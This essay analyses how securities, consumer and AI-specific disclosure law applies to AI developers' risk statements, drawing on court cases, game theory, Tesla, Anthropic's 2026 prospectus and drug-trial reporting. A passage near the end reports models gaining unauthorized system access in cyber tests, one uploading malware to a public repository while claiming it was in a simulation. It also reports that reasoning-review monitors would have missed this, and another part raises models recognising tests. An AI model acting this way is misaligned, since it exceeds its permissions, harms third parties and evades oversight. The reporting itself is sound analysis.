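| The largest customer may leave | 30% | The company loses $3 billion in value | 0 | $900 million |
| The model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice | 50% | Two people die and the company loses $100 million | 1 | $50 million |
| The model could help someone start a pandemic | 1 in 10,000 | A million people die and the company becomes worthless | 100 | $30 million |

The last two columns show the chance multiplied by the harm, and they rank the three facts in opposite orders. Shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, so the magnitude of their loss can't exceed $300 billion, however many people die. Someone with $10,000 in shares has an expected loss of $1 from the pandemic risk, which a company lawyer could plausibly call immaterial.

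NYU Law's case summary, *Basic Inc. v. Levinson*, describes the materiality test as probability multiplied by magnitude, but the Court wrote of "balancing" the two. The Court's comparison of a merger to a company's death suggests that a total loss deserves attention sooner than an ordinary one, though it gave no number for how much sooner.

For the public, multiplying probability by magnitude has the opposite fault, because nothing limits the magnitude. A one-in-100-million chance of killing all eight billion people comes to 80 expected deaths, far more than from the medical advice. If the product alone determined materiality, developers would have to disclose every far-fetched route to extinction, and readers would get the avalanche of information that the justices feared in *TSC*.

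The one-in-10,000 figure is also uncertain. Analysts can estimate the odds of a merger from thousands of past attempts, but nobody has a record of pandemics started with a chatbot's help. If honest estimates range from one in a million to one in a thousand, expected deaths range from 1 to 1,000, and the pandemic risk could be anywhere from equal to the risk from the medical advice to a thousand times greater.

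Combining the two tests helps somewhat. Most readers already know that people might misuse AI to make weapons, so repeating it barely changes the total mix, but a finding that changes the estimated probability does alter the mix. Suppose the published evidence supported a probability of one in 10,000, and an unpublished test result led the developer's own staff to estimate one in 1,000. The estimate of expected deaths would rise by 900 a year, and the public would plainly want to know about the result. For investors, the same result would raise the expected loss to $300 million, which is a tenth of a percent of the company's value and still only a third of the expected loss from the customer.

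The company's behavior can also be evidence of materiality, much as board resolutions were in *Basic*. If the directors delayed a release over a test result, they will find it hard to argue later that no reasonable reader would have cared about the result.

### Opinions that imply homework

No test can prove a model safe, so many statements about catastrophic risk are opinions. The leading case on opinions is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers Dist. Council Constr. Industry Pension Fund* (2015). Omnicare, which provided pharmacy services to nursing homes, wrote in the filing for a share offering that it believed its contracts were legal. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks, and pension funds that had bought the shares also sued.

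The justices held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. It can still mislead by omission, because readers may reasonably infer something about how the speaker formed it. "We believe our conduct is lawful" could mislead if the company never consulted a lawyer, or if its lawyers advised the opposite. It would not mislead merely because one junior attorney had doubts while six senior colleagues approved. Precise figures also imply a basis, so an executive who says he believes there are 1.3 million televisions in the warehouse gives the impression that somebody counted them.

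"We believe this model poses no serious biological risk" likewise implies that someone competent assessed the risk. If the only check was a short multiple-choice quiz, or if the head of biosecurity had objected, the statement could be a half-truth even if the writer believed it.

The example of the seven lawyers fits catastrophic risk less well. Imagine that six safety researchers put the yearly chance of disaster at one in a million and a seventh puts it at one in a hundred. Their average is about one in 700, and nearly all of it comes from the seventh estimate. The seventh researcher may be wrong, but readers who see only the majority's view don't see the estimate that most affects the average.

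Under *Omnicare*, an opinion also has to be read in context, including any hedges. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, OpenAI's admission that it could not robustly measure long-range autonomy would therefore count in its favor, at least with readers who saw it.

### Silence and half-truths

*Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.*, a 2024 U.S. Supreme Court case, involved a company that owned a business storing products including a heavy fuel oil with about 3% sulfur. A United Nations agency had adopted a 0.5% sulfur limit for ships' fuel, starting in 2020, but Macquarie did not discuss the limit in its public offering documents. When Macquarie announced in 2018 that customers had contracted for less storage, its share price fell 41%. An investor sued, arguing that an SEC regulation had required the company to disclose such a trend.

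The Court unanimously held that "pure omissions" do not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 at issue, even when another rule requires disclosure. The investor must point to a statement that the missing fact made misleading. Justice Sonia Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who eats a whole cake and either doesn't tell his parents or tells them he had dessert.

Section 11 of the Securities Act gives buyers in a share offering more protection. They can sue over required facts missing from a registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus, without proving intent to deceive. A developer could therefore face a private lawsuit for omitting a required fact from its prospectus, but might not for the same omission in a later quarterly report. Separately, the SEC can enforce its disclosure rules against a company that stays silent.

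The Court described a pure omission as saying nothing in circumstances that give the silence no "special significance". In AI reports, whether silence has that significance depends on the reader. Experts are used to finding a section on biological weapons in a leading model's system card, and would wonder why if it were missing. Someone reading her first system card would not notice the gap.

### Risks that had already happened

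Companies often list dangers that "could" or "may" harm them. By April 2018, Google had discovered that a flaw in its social network Google+ had left users' data exposed for three years. An internal memo had warned of serious consequences if the problem became public. That month, and again in July, Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Those risk factors included the possibility that privacy concerns could damage its reputation.

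The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let a shareholder lawsuit over these reports proceed in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2021). It reasoned that a warning about what "could" happen can mislead investors if the company knows it has already happened. Alphabet objected that it had fixed the flaw before filing the reports, but the judges were not persuaded. They contrasted the case with an earlier one against Tesla, which failed partly because Tesla had acknowledged that it had already run into the kind of difficulties it was warning about.

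The Ninth Circuit followed this reasoning again in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023). Facebook had warned in its annual report for 2016 that misuse of users' data could harm its business, although the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already taken data from millions of people and Facebook knew of it. One judge dissented on this point, and all the judges on the panel rejected the challenge to some of Facebook's other warnings, including one about security breaches.

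The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in November 2024 and dismissed it 16 days later in a one-sentence order (*Facebook, Inc. v. Amalgamated Bank*, 2024). The dismissal left the Ninth Circuit's ruling in place (Mann, *Justices dismiss Facebook-Cambridge Analytica data breach dispute*). Coyne (2025) points out in *Facebook v. Amalgamated Bank* that it also left lower courts without guidance on how to judge such warnings. The Ninth Circuit had decided only that the shareholders' allegations were strong enough for the cases to continue, not that either company had committed fraud.

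If an AI developer's model had escaped a test environment and attacked another company, the developer would take a legal risk by writing only that its models "may" act outside its control. Adding "as one of them did in July" would remove most of that risk.

Test results are harder to classify. If a model helps with a simulated attack, the dangerous ability is real but nobody has been harmed. *Alphabet* offers some support for requiring disclosure at that stage, since the Ninth Circuit thought the risk had plausibly turned into harm once Google found the flaw and faced the danger that it would become public. But that flaw was in a product people were using, which differs from a laboratory result, so the ruling doesn't settle whether companies must disclose test results.

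### What the AI laws add

California's SB 53 bars frontier developers from making a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. It also bars large developers from misleading anyone about whether they follow their safety frameworks. The ban is broad enough to cover spoken remarks, such as those on a podcast, as well as documents. Like the part of Rule 10b-5 at issue in *Macquarie*, it applies only when a developer makes a statement. The Act deals with silence separately, by penalizing large developers that fail to publish or send the documents it requires.

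The ban does not apply if the developer made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable under the circumstances, so an honest but careless claim gets no protection. This makes California's SB 53 stricter than Rule 10b-5 in one respect. Investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must show that the company intended to deceive them or was extremely reckless, and must plead facts that strongly suggest it. SB 53 has no such requirement, though it doesn't specify who has to prove good faith.

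Enforcement of SB 53 is much weaker than in securities law. Only the state's attorney general can sue, and the penalty is at most $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only large developers can be fined, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under SB 53. The Act leaves other laws in force, so the same statement could also lead to a securities or consumer-protection case.

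Fines for misleading the regulator can be far higher in the EU. Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include intentionally or negligently supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the Commission formally requests it. For a developer with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, six hundred times California's maximum for one violation. Article 101 does not require an omission to be material, although the Commission must consider the gravity of the offense when it sets the fine.

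General consumer law covers much of what developers tell their customers. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement on deception, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably, and material if it is likely to affect their choices about a product. The agency need not prove intent. California is using its own unfair-competition law in its suit against OpenAI. These laws are better suited to protecting customers, such as a parent choosing a chatbot for a child, than people who never use the product but would die in a pandemic it helped to cause.

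### Material to whom

Securities law uses the standard of a reasonable investor, and consumer law that of a reasonable consumer. SB 53 doesn't specify which reader counts, so a court applying it to a system card would have to decide whether "misleading" means misleading to a biosecurity expert or to a customer who skimmed the first page.

Suppose outside testers have ten hours to test a model, and the company reports that they "found no universal jailbreak", meaning none that worked on every harmful request. A safety researcher who reads this next to a description of the testing will see a modest result. On a customer page that omits the time limit, the same words make the safeguards seem close to unbreakable. The time limit hardly matters to an investor unless a failure of the safeguards would lose the company a large contract.

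Suppose a model often recognized when it was being tested. Researchers would have to reconsider every score for good behavior, because the model might act differently when it did not detect a test. The developer could leave this out of a page about prices and speed without misleading anyone. If the page also stated that the model had passed its safety tests, the omission would make that statement a half-truth.

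In consumer law, when a company aims a claim at a particular group, such as children or people with an illness, the Federal Trade Commission already considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it.

Investors also have the help of a share price, which other readers lack. In *Basic*, the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that the share price in a well-developed market reflects most public information, so people who rely on the price rely indirectly on that information. If the truth reaches the market from another source, a company can argue that its misleading statement no longer distorted the price. A bad result on page 140 of a system card may therefore reach a shareholder through the price even if she never opens the document. Someone deciding whether to let a chatbot run her computer has no such price to rely on, and for her the total mix is probably the launch post and perhaps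 a news story.

Courts also expect investors to discount boasting. The Ninth Circuit treats vague optimism from executives as generally harmless because professional investors and most amateurs know how to devalue it. That assumption is reasonable for someone reading a prospectus, but less reliable for a teenager who reads that a chatbot is "built with safety at its core".

### Whether liability silences developers

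Stricter liability could make reports less informative, for reasons that run as follows:

1. The law can punish a company for a misleading statement but often not for silence.
2. Materiality has no bright line, so the company cannot be sure in advance which statements a court will find misleading.
3. The possible cost of a misjudged statement exceeds what the company gains by being frank.
4. The company can lower its risk by saying less, or by using language too vague or too general to be wrong.
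5. Therefore, stricter liability produces silence and boilerplate.

The uncertainty is real, since the Supreme Court has repeatedly refused to draw a bright line, and lawyers do respond with general language. Within about a week of the *Alphabet* ruling, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *De-Risking Your Risk Disclosures* suggested that companies consider a disclaimer saying that listing a risk doesn't mean it has not already happened. Investors can't learn from such a disclaimer whether it has. After *Omnicare*, Parker Poe (2015) recommended separating opinion from fact with phrases such as "we believe".

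The same advice also had better effects. Morrison Foerster warned companies not to report "no material changes" once a risk had materialized, and Cooley PubCo (2021), a law firm's blog, concluded that they should review their risk factors regularly. Marking an opinion as an opinion makes a report more accurate. Such advice shows what lawyers told companies, which is weaker evidence than a count of what the companies then wrote.

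The legal risk of being frank also depends on which law applies. A securities class action after a 41% fall in the share price can threaten a company, while having to pay $1 million matters little to a developer with billions in revenue. But silence can lose a developer sales, because a hospital or a bank may not buy a model whose maker won't discuss its test results.

A safe harbor, a rule that protects certain statements from liability, can reduce the pressure. Under a 1995 federal law, investors generally cannot win a private lawsuit over a company's forecast if the company labeled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings about what could prove it wrong. Boilerplate warnings are not supposed to qualify. The protection doesn't cover statements about present facts, such as the result of a test already run. It also doesn't cover initial public offerings, so a developer cannot use it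 for the prospectus when it first sells shares to the public. SB 53's good-faith exception works similarly, but its requirement that a statement be "reasonable under the circumstances" brings back some of the uncertainty that a safe harbor should remove.

Requiring companies to speak weakens the argument that a ban on misleading statements encourages silence, because they can no longer stay silent altogether. Readers debated this in the comments under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, an explainer by tlevin. One commenter objected that the ban gives companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The reply was that large developers can't avoid it, because they have to publish a framework and summaries of their risk assessments. The commenter answered that companies can still choose to say nothing in podcasts and blog posts.

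SB 53 requires a large developer to include its test results in a transparency report but lets it decide how much detail to give, which leaves room for boilerplate. If the law required developers to report how many attacks were tried, how many succeeded and how much time the testers had, vague language would no longer satisfy it.

The chilling argument is most convincing for voluntary remarks. An executive who privately thinks the chance of disaster is 10% gains little legally by mentioning it in an interview. The good-faith exception would probably protect her if she had sound reasons for the figure, but her lawyers would still prefer that she not mention it.

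## Telling one audience and not another

Selective disclosure means giving important information to one audience and not to another. For example, an executive may leave her estimate of the chance of disaster out of an interview but share it with a regulator, a large shareholder or an outside tester. A company can disclose selectively without writing anything misleading if it tells one group everything and the other nothing.

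### The American rule for investors

Before 2000, American companies often warned favored stock analysts about a bad quarter before they warned everyone else, which let the analysts' clients sell first. The SEC also worried that analysts were writing more favorable reports to keep their access to managers. In August 2000 it adopted Regulation FD, short for "fair disclosure", which bans this kind of selective disclosure.

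The rule applies when a public company gives material information that isn't yet public to brokers, investment advisers, fund managers, or shareholders who could be expected to trade on it. It covers disclosures by senior officials and by any employee who regularly talks to such people. If the disclosure is intentional, the company must publish the information at the same time. If it is unintentional, the company must publish promptly after a senior official finds out, within 24 hours or by the start of the next day's trading, whichever is later.

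In a typical case, AT&T learned in March 2016 that weak smartphone sales would leave its quarterly revenue more than $1 billion short of what analysts expected. According to the SEC, its investor-relations staff then phoned analysts at about 20 firms and gave them internal sales figures so that they would lower their forecasts. AT&T settled in 2022 for $6.25 million without admitting wrongdoing.

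The main exception covers people who must keep the information confidential, either because they owe the company a duty of confidence, as its lawyers, bankers and accountants do, or because they have expressly agreed to. A recipient who trades on the information anyway risks an insider-trading case, so the exception is unlikely to cause the harm that the rule is meant to prevent.

AI developers come under the rule once they sell shares to the public. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus for its initial public offering, describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by "strategic business partners". Suppose that after the offering Anthropic told one of these partners about an alarming test result on an unreleased model. If the result was material to investors and the partner might trade, Anthropic would have to either get the partner to agree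 to keep the result confidential or announce it publicly.

### What happened after the rule

Opponents of Regulation FD predicted that companies would disclose less. Heflin, Subramanyam and Zhang (2003), in *Regulation FD and the Financial Information Environment*, found no sign that investors had less information ahead of earnings announcements, and companies were publishing more forward-looking statements than before. Bailey, Li and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation Fair Disclosure and Earnings Information*, also found more voluntary announcements, but only about the current quarter. Analysts' forecasts differed more from one another, as expected if analysts had lost some private guidance. The rule's effect is hard to isolate because the dot-com crash and a change in how American exchanges quoted prices came within months of it.

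Small companies seem to have done worse. Gomes, Gorton and Madureira (2007), in *SEC Regulation Fair Disclosure, Information, and the Cost of Capital*, found that these companies lost analyst coverage and had to pay more to raise money, especially if their business was complicated to explain. A public announcement apparently couldn't replace a long conversation with an analyst who could ask questions. This is a reason to worry about applying the same rule to AI test results, which are among the hardest kinds of corporate information to explain.

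The rule also didn't remove the advantage of knowing the managers. Solomon and Soltes (2015), in *What Are We Meeting For?*, studied one company's records of its private meetings with investors, all held after the rule took effect. Hedge funds that had met the managers later made better-timed trades in the company's shares. The managers may not have broken the law, since a skilled investor can learn a lot from remarks that aren't individually material.

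### Why regulators and the public are different

Shareholders trade against one another, so an investor who hears about a bad quarter a day early can sell to someone who would have refused the price if she had known too. The seller's gain is the buyer's loss, and releasing the news to everyone at once is a sensible remedy.

A regulator that knows about a model's weakness is supposed to use that knowledge on the public's behalf, and it doesn't profit at the public's expense. If developers had to publish whatever they told the regulator, they would probably tell it less. Regulation FD doesn't cover communications with government agencies, so it doesn't apply to the confidential summaries that SB 53 requires.

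The SEC's worry about access does apply to AI developers. A developer can reward friendly testers and journalists with early access to its next model, much as companies once rewarded friendly analysts. The public also makes decisions that a regulator can't make for it, such as whom to vote for and whether to let a chatbot read the family's email. For those decisions, people need a version that the regulator's doesn't contradict, even if it isn't the same one.

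### One statement for two audiences

In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989), Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons worked out when a speaker will be honest with two listeners who want different things. "Cheap talk" means statements that cost nothing to make and that the listener can't check. In their theory, adding a second listener can make a speaker more or less honest, depending on the incentives.

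In this example, a developer knows whether its new model is highly capable. Investors like a capable model, but the regulator will restrict one. The developer's payoff is 0 with either audience if that audience thinks the model is ordinary, and the payoffs below are relative to this.

| Is the model highly capable? | If investors think so | If the regulator thinks so | If both think so |
|---|---|---|---|
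| Yes | +3 | −2 | +1 |
| No | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The gain from investors is smaller when the claim is false, perhaps because customers soon find out.

In private, the developer tells investors that the model is capable whether or not it is, since both 3 and 1 are better than 0. It tells the regulator that the model is ordinary whether or not it is, since 0 is better than −2. Investors and regulators who understand these incentives learn nothing about the model from what the developer says.

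Now suppose the developer has to make one public statement. Calling the model capable earns it 3 − 2 = +1 if that is true and 1 − 2 = −1 if it is false. The developer does best by telling the truth, so both audiences can believe the statement. Farrell and Gibbons use the term "mutual discipline" for cases like this, where neither audience could get an honest answer alone but both get one when they are addressed together.

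The example assumes that the developer knows the truth, that there are only two possible statements, that the payoffs add up, and that everyone understands them. It also assumes that the developer can't privately explain to the regulator afterwards what it meant. Even then, the developer could still be dishonest. If both audiences have decided to ignore everything it says, it has no reason to be truthful, which gives them no reason to start listening.

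Speaking publicly doesn't help if the regulator's reaction is too weak or too strong. The developer is honest only if the loss from that reaction is between 1 and 3. With a loss of 0.5 instead of 2, calling the model capable has a payoff of +2.5 when true and +0.5 when false, so the developer always says it, even when it is hype. With a loss of 4, the payoffs are −1 and −3, so the developer never says it and has a reason to hide a model that really is dangerous.

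Speaking publicly can also lead a developer to lie when it would have told a regulator the truth in private. Suppose the developer may have found a serious flaw. Compared with denying it, reporting the flaw to the regulator is worth +1 to the developer if the flaw is real, because the regulator helps to contain it, and −1 if it isn't, because an investigation wastes everyone's time. In private, the developer therefore tells the truth. But if investors also hear about the flaw, their reaction lowers the developer's payoff by 3 whether or not the flaw is real. Reporting it publicly is then worth −2 if it is real and −4 if it isn't, so the developer always denies it. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion, and it is probably the best theoretical argument for confidential filings.

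Confidentiality helps when a developer needs to report a flaw that a regulator can fix but investors would punish. It does harm when the developer is describing how capable a model is, because the developer wants to impress investors and reassure regulators.

### Tesla's two descriptions of one system

Tesla had similar incentives, with car buyers instead of investors. California requires companies that test autonomous vehicles on public roads to get a permit and to report how often a human had to take over. Driver-assistance systems, which need a person watching at all times, are exempt.

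In December 2020 a Tesla lawyer told the California Department of Motor Vehicles that neither Autopilot nor "Full Self-Driving Capability" made its cars autonomous. In March 2021, according to a department memo, Tesla's director of Autopilot software said on a call that a tweet by the chief executive, Elon Musk, did not match "engineering reality". PlainSite, a legal-transparency website, published these records after requesting them from the state.

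Meanwhile, customers could buy "Full Self-Driving Capability" for $10,000. Tesla's website described a system designed for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", but it also stated that the current features needed active supervision and did not make the car autonomous. The fine print matched what Tesla told the regulator, while the product's name and the description of what it would become suggested a car that could drive itself.

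The department accused Tesla of false advertising in July 2022. Tesla answered that the department had known about the product names for years without objecting. In December 2025 the department adopted an administrative judge's finding that the terms "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" had been misleading. It gave Tesla time to correct its marketing to avoid a 30-day suspension of its license to sell cars in the state. Tesla had already added "(Supervised)" to the Full Self-Driving name. After Tesla also stopped using "Autopilot" in its California marketing, the department announced in February 2026 that it would not suspend the license.

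The regulator could read Tesla's public advertising as easily as any customer, which in the two-audience example should have kept Tesla honest. But Tesla could also tell the regulator privately that its system was more modest than its name suggested, which removed most of the risk of making the public claim. The regulator had both descriptions by the end of 2020 and took five years to reach a finding. Tesla's description stayed in use for years, whereas the case of the robotaxi company Cruise concerned its account of a single crash.

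### A regulator that asks about the difference

The SEC has a quicker method, which is to ask companies about the difference between their reports. By 2021 many companies were publishing long sustainability reports for customers, employees and campaigners but writing much less about climate in their financial filings. That September, SEC staff published a sample of the letter they might send these companies. The first question was "what consideration you gave to providing the same type of climate-related disclosure" in the filings as in the sustainability reports.

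The letter allows for differences between the two documents. A company can reply that the extra information isn't material to investors, and many did. But someone at the company has to work out a reason and sign it, and the SEC publishes the letter and the reply after the review. This takes the regulator little work, since the company's two documents are already public and staff only have to read them side by side.

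For AI, a regulator would have to look for omissions both in what developers tell investors and in what they tell customers. It could ask why a developer's system card describes a danger that its prospectus leaves out, and why the prospectus contains a warning that customers never see.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic filed its preliminary prospectus on 26 October 2026 and an amended version with newer financial results a week later (Tsai 2026, *Anthropic S-1*). About 90 of the prospectus's roughly 300 pages deal with risk. Its cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not judged "the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus", so investors can't assume a regulator has verified it. Ten weeks earlier, the company had published a 186-page risk report for a more expert audience. Three subjects appear in both the prospectus and Anthropic's other statements.

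**Human extinction.** Anthropic told investors that "concerns have been raised both within our organization" and elsewhere that advanced AI without proper safeguards could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", in a sentence quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). The sentence gives no odds and doesn't identify who at Anthropic is concerned. Yet Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. One of the company's researchers has also put it above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

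In the August risk report, by contrast, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low". The previous report's rating was "very low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary written for security specialists. The "low" rating doesn't contradict Amodei's estimate of "10% to 25%", because it covers particular Anthropic models over a period that ended in July, while his estimate covers AI in general, including models that nobody has built yet.

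It is less clear whether the prospectus should have included his figure. If the chance of extinction is 10%, someone who buys $10,000 of shares has an expected loss of $1,000 from extinction alone. She would face the same loss with shares in a supermarket chain, so the figure might not affect her decision. For that reason, and because the figure was already public, a securities lawyer could reasonably leave it out. But someone who read only the prospectus would probably underestimate how worried the company's leaders are, which would matter more to her as a voter than as a shareholder.

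Investors hope that Claude will speed up Anthropic's own work, which many safety researchers fear. Nolan reports that Anthropic told investors its models write a growing share of its code and "increasingly perform our research, including our safety research". Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the core of the business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it can't do this.

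Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) kept its rating of the risk from automated research at "low". According to the security commentary, Anthropic was noticeably less confident in this rating than before, because models had begun to score near the maximum on its best tests, which could no longer measure further progress. The report's opening pages also list an updated threshold for research automation among the changes to Anthropic's policy.

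The risk of catastrophe can be low even with a great deal of automation, if the safeguards are good. But a reader who saw only the rating could easily think the company was far from the goal it was describing to investors. The prospectus is more informative about the danger. In it, Anthropic warned that misaligned behavior inside the company "could undermine that work". It added that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". Anyone can read a prospectus, so Anthropic was making the attractive claim and admitting the danger to both audiences.

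*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed system settings and looked at someone's personal information. The company said it had found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

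Anthropic gave the same reassurance in a much longer technical assessment of the incidents, which also included findings that weaken it. In the most worrying incident, Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository used by Python programmers, and fifteen systems installed it. The model kept writing that it was in a simulation despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of the episode with stronger hints that the target was real, the model mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

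Anthropic also tested whether its monitors would have caught the attack. New monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. Monitors that review a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted its reasoning that nothing real was at stake. So even if no model tried to evade oversight, an investor would be wrong to infer that every form of oversight would have worked.

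The wording on safeguards is harder to defend. Anthropic told investors that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", which is the kind of admission that the *Alphabet* ruling encourages. But in the same sentence, as ABC News quotes it, Anthropic warned that they "may fail to operate as intended". It had already disclosed in the risk report that its classifiers, programs that screen for dangerous content, had a gap that went unnoticed for eleven months. The discovery led Anthropic to raise its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons.

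Read alone, "may fail" presents something that had already happened as a possibility. This is far from proof of a violation, because a court would consider the whole filing and the fact that the gap was public. But "have failed and may fail again" would have been more accurate and still short.

### Too alarming or too mild

Reporters mostly found the warnings extreme. Mills called them "the wildest IPO risk factors in history", and Nolan judged them similarly. Axios, where Mills writes, counted 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in the filing for Meta's share offering.

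Mowshowitz concluded nearly the opposite, that Anthropic was "downplaying the danger quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. He points out that existential risk comes up only briefly and in the passive voice, and that Anthropic treats most alignment problems as ordinary business problems.

The two sides compare the warning about the end of humanity with different things. It is extraordinary next to other companies' prospectuses, which usually warn about competitors and interest rates, but mild next to what Anthropic's own leaders have told the public. Mowshowitz makes the second comparison, which is more useful for deciding whether two versions agree, and the wording on extinction supports him. The wording on research automation supports him less, because a company trying only to sound normal would be unlikely to tell investors that it may lose the ability to measure whether its products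 are safe.

The word count is weak evidence either way, because few small investors will read 69,800 words to find the sentence about the failing safeguards.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, argues that Anthropic's prospectus treats harms to other people only as possible costs to the company. By his reading, it mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions workers losing their skills. He wants the company to publish a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", about the harms to everyone else.

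Chakravorti's criticism is a little unfair to a prospectus, which is written for investors. But it has more force against Anthropic than it would against most companies, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and acknowledges on the prospectus's cover that it must balance its stockholders' interests against those of people its conduct materially affects. The risk report covers some of what Chakravorti wants, but it is limited to catastrophes and so leaves out harms such as doctors losing their skills.

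Chakravorti also noticed Anthropic's warning to investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". This may explain some of the cautious phrasing, because the risk of litigation gives Anthropic's lawyers a good reason to prefer "concerns have been raised" to a sentence that names the chief executive and gives a percentage.

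## What is lost when technical findings are summarised

Anthropic's prospectus is one document from one company, so it can't show how often short versions mislead, or in which direction. Researchers need many pairs of long and short accounts of the same findings to learn that. Medicine has such pairs, partly because American drug companies must give their regulator trial results even if they never publish them.

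### The same drug trials in two sets of documents

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States has to report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The agency receives the plan for each trial before it starts, so the company can't later hide the trial or change what it was supposed to measure. Doctors mostly learn about trials from medical journals, which publish only some of them.

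*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008) compared the FDA's files with journal articles for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. The FDA had judged 38 trials positive and the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals published 37 of the 38 positive trials. Of the other 36, they left 22 unpublished, published 11 in a way that conveyed a positive result, and published 3 with results that matched the FDA's judgement. A doctor reading the journals would have found 51 trials, of which 48 (94%) appeared positive, whereas the FDA had judged 38 of 74 (51%) positive.

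Missing trials account for about half of this gap, and favorable write-ups account for the rest. If journals had published the same 51 trials with the FDA's verdicts, 37 of them, or 73%, would have been positive. An AI developer could also leave out a test or describe a bad result as a good one. Someone comparing its launch post with its system card might catch the misdescribed result, but not a test missing from both.

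The drugs' apparent benefit was 32% larger overall in the journals than in the FDA's data, and between 11% and 69% larger for individual drugs. The overall difference was smaller than the difference in their apparent success rate.

In an update with the same main title, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) studied 30 trials of four newer antidepressants, with 13,747 patients. Journals reported all 15 positive trials as positive and 7 of the 15 negative trials accurately. For the older drugs, the update counted 4 of 37 negative trials as accurately reported. Journals overstated the benefit of the newer drugs by 0.05 on a standard scale, down from 0.10 for the older ones, and the overstatement disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. The researchers think new rules on registering trials and posting results played a major part in the improvement,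 although lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of it anyway.

Six of the eight remaining negative trials stayed unpublished. The other two, both of the drug desvenlafaxine, appeared together in one paper that reported a positive result. Turner and colleagues found that pooling the trials alone would not have made the result significant. The paper also replaced the planned method for handling patients who dropped out, and this produced the significant result reported in the abstract. The separate results, neither of them significant, began on the fifth page of the results section, so a reader who got that far had enough information to see the problem.

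Both studies cover one class of drugs and look at benefits, not side effects. They also compare published papers with a regulator's reviews, which is a harder test than comparing two documents that a company chose to publish.

### Spin in the abstract

Medical researchers call reporting "spin" when it makes a treatment look better than its results justify. *Reporting and interpretation of randomized controlled trials with statistically nonsignificant results* (2010), by the epidemiologist Isabelle Boutron and her colleagues, examined 72 trials that had found no statistically significant difference on their main outcome. The trials came from 616 reports published in December 2006. Two readers checked each one with a standard form and found spin in 13 titles, in the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58%) and in the conclusions of 36 main texts (50%). These rates apply only to trials with disappointing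 results, where researchers have the most reason to emphasise anything favourable.

Full papers aren't reliably less slanted than their abstracts. *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* examined reports of 93 heart trials and found spin somewhere in 57% of abstracts and 67% of main texts. Main texts are longer and have more room for spin, so the higher figure doesn't prove that they were more slanted. But checking a summary against a longer document by the same people can miss a slant that both share, so an AI launch post could match its system card sentence for sentence and still mislead.

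Spin usually consists of ordinary choices about wording and emphasis. *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* found it in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer. Twenty of those 25 used optimistic language, such as calling a nonsignificant result "encouraging", twelve stressed a secondary result, and none had switched its analysis.

*Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results* (2014) tested whether spin affects readers. In the experiment, 300 clinicians were randomly assigned to read a cancer trial abstract, either the original with spin or a version rewritten without it. Those who read the original rated the treatment 0.71 points more beneficial on a scale from 0 to 10 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35). The effect is modest, and the interval nearly reaches zero. The clinicians who read spin also rated the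 trial as less rigorous and were more interested in reading the full article, so some may have suspected a problem. All the participants were experienced researchers, and most people who read about a new chatbot have much less practice at spotting a weak result.

A summary can also overstate a negative result. A trial that finds no significant benefit may have been too small to detect one. *Reporting and interpretation of results from clinical trials* examined 94 trial reports containing 120 treatment comparisons. For 65 of these, the trial authors concluded that the treatment had no benefit. Most reports gave confidence intervals and p-values, but only three mentioned uncertainty when drawing conclusions.

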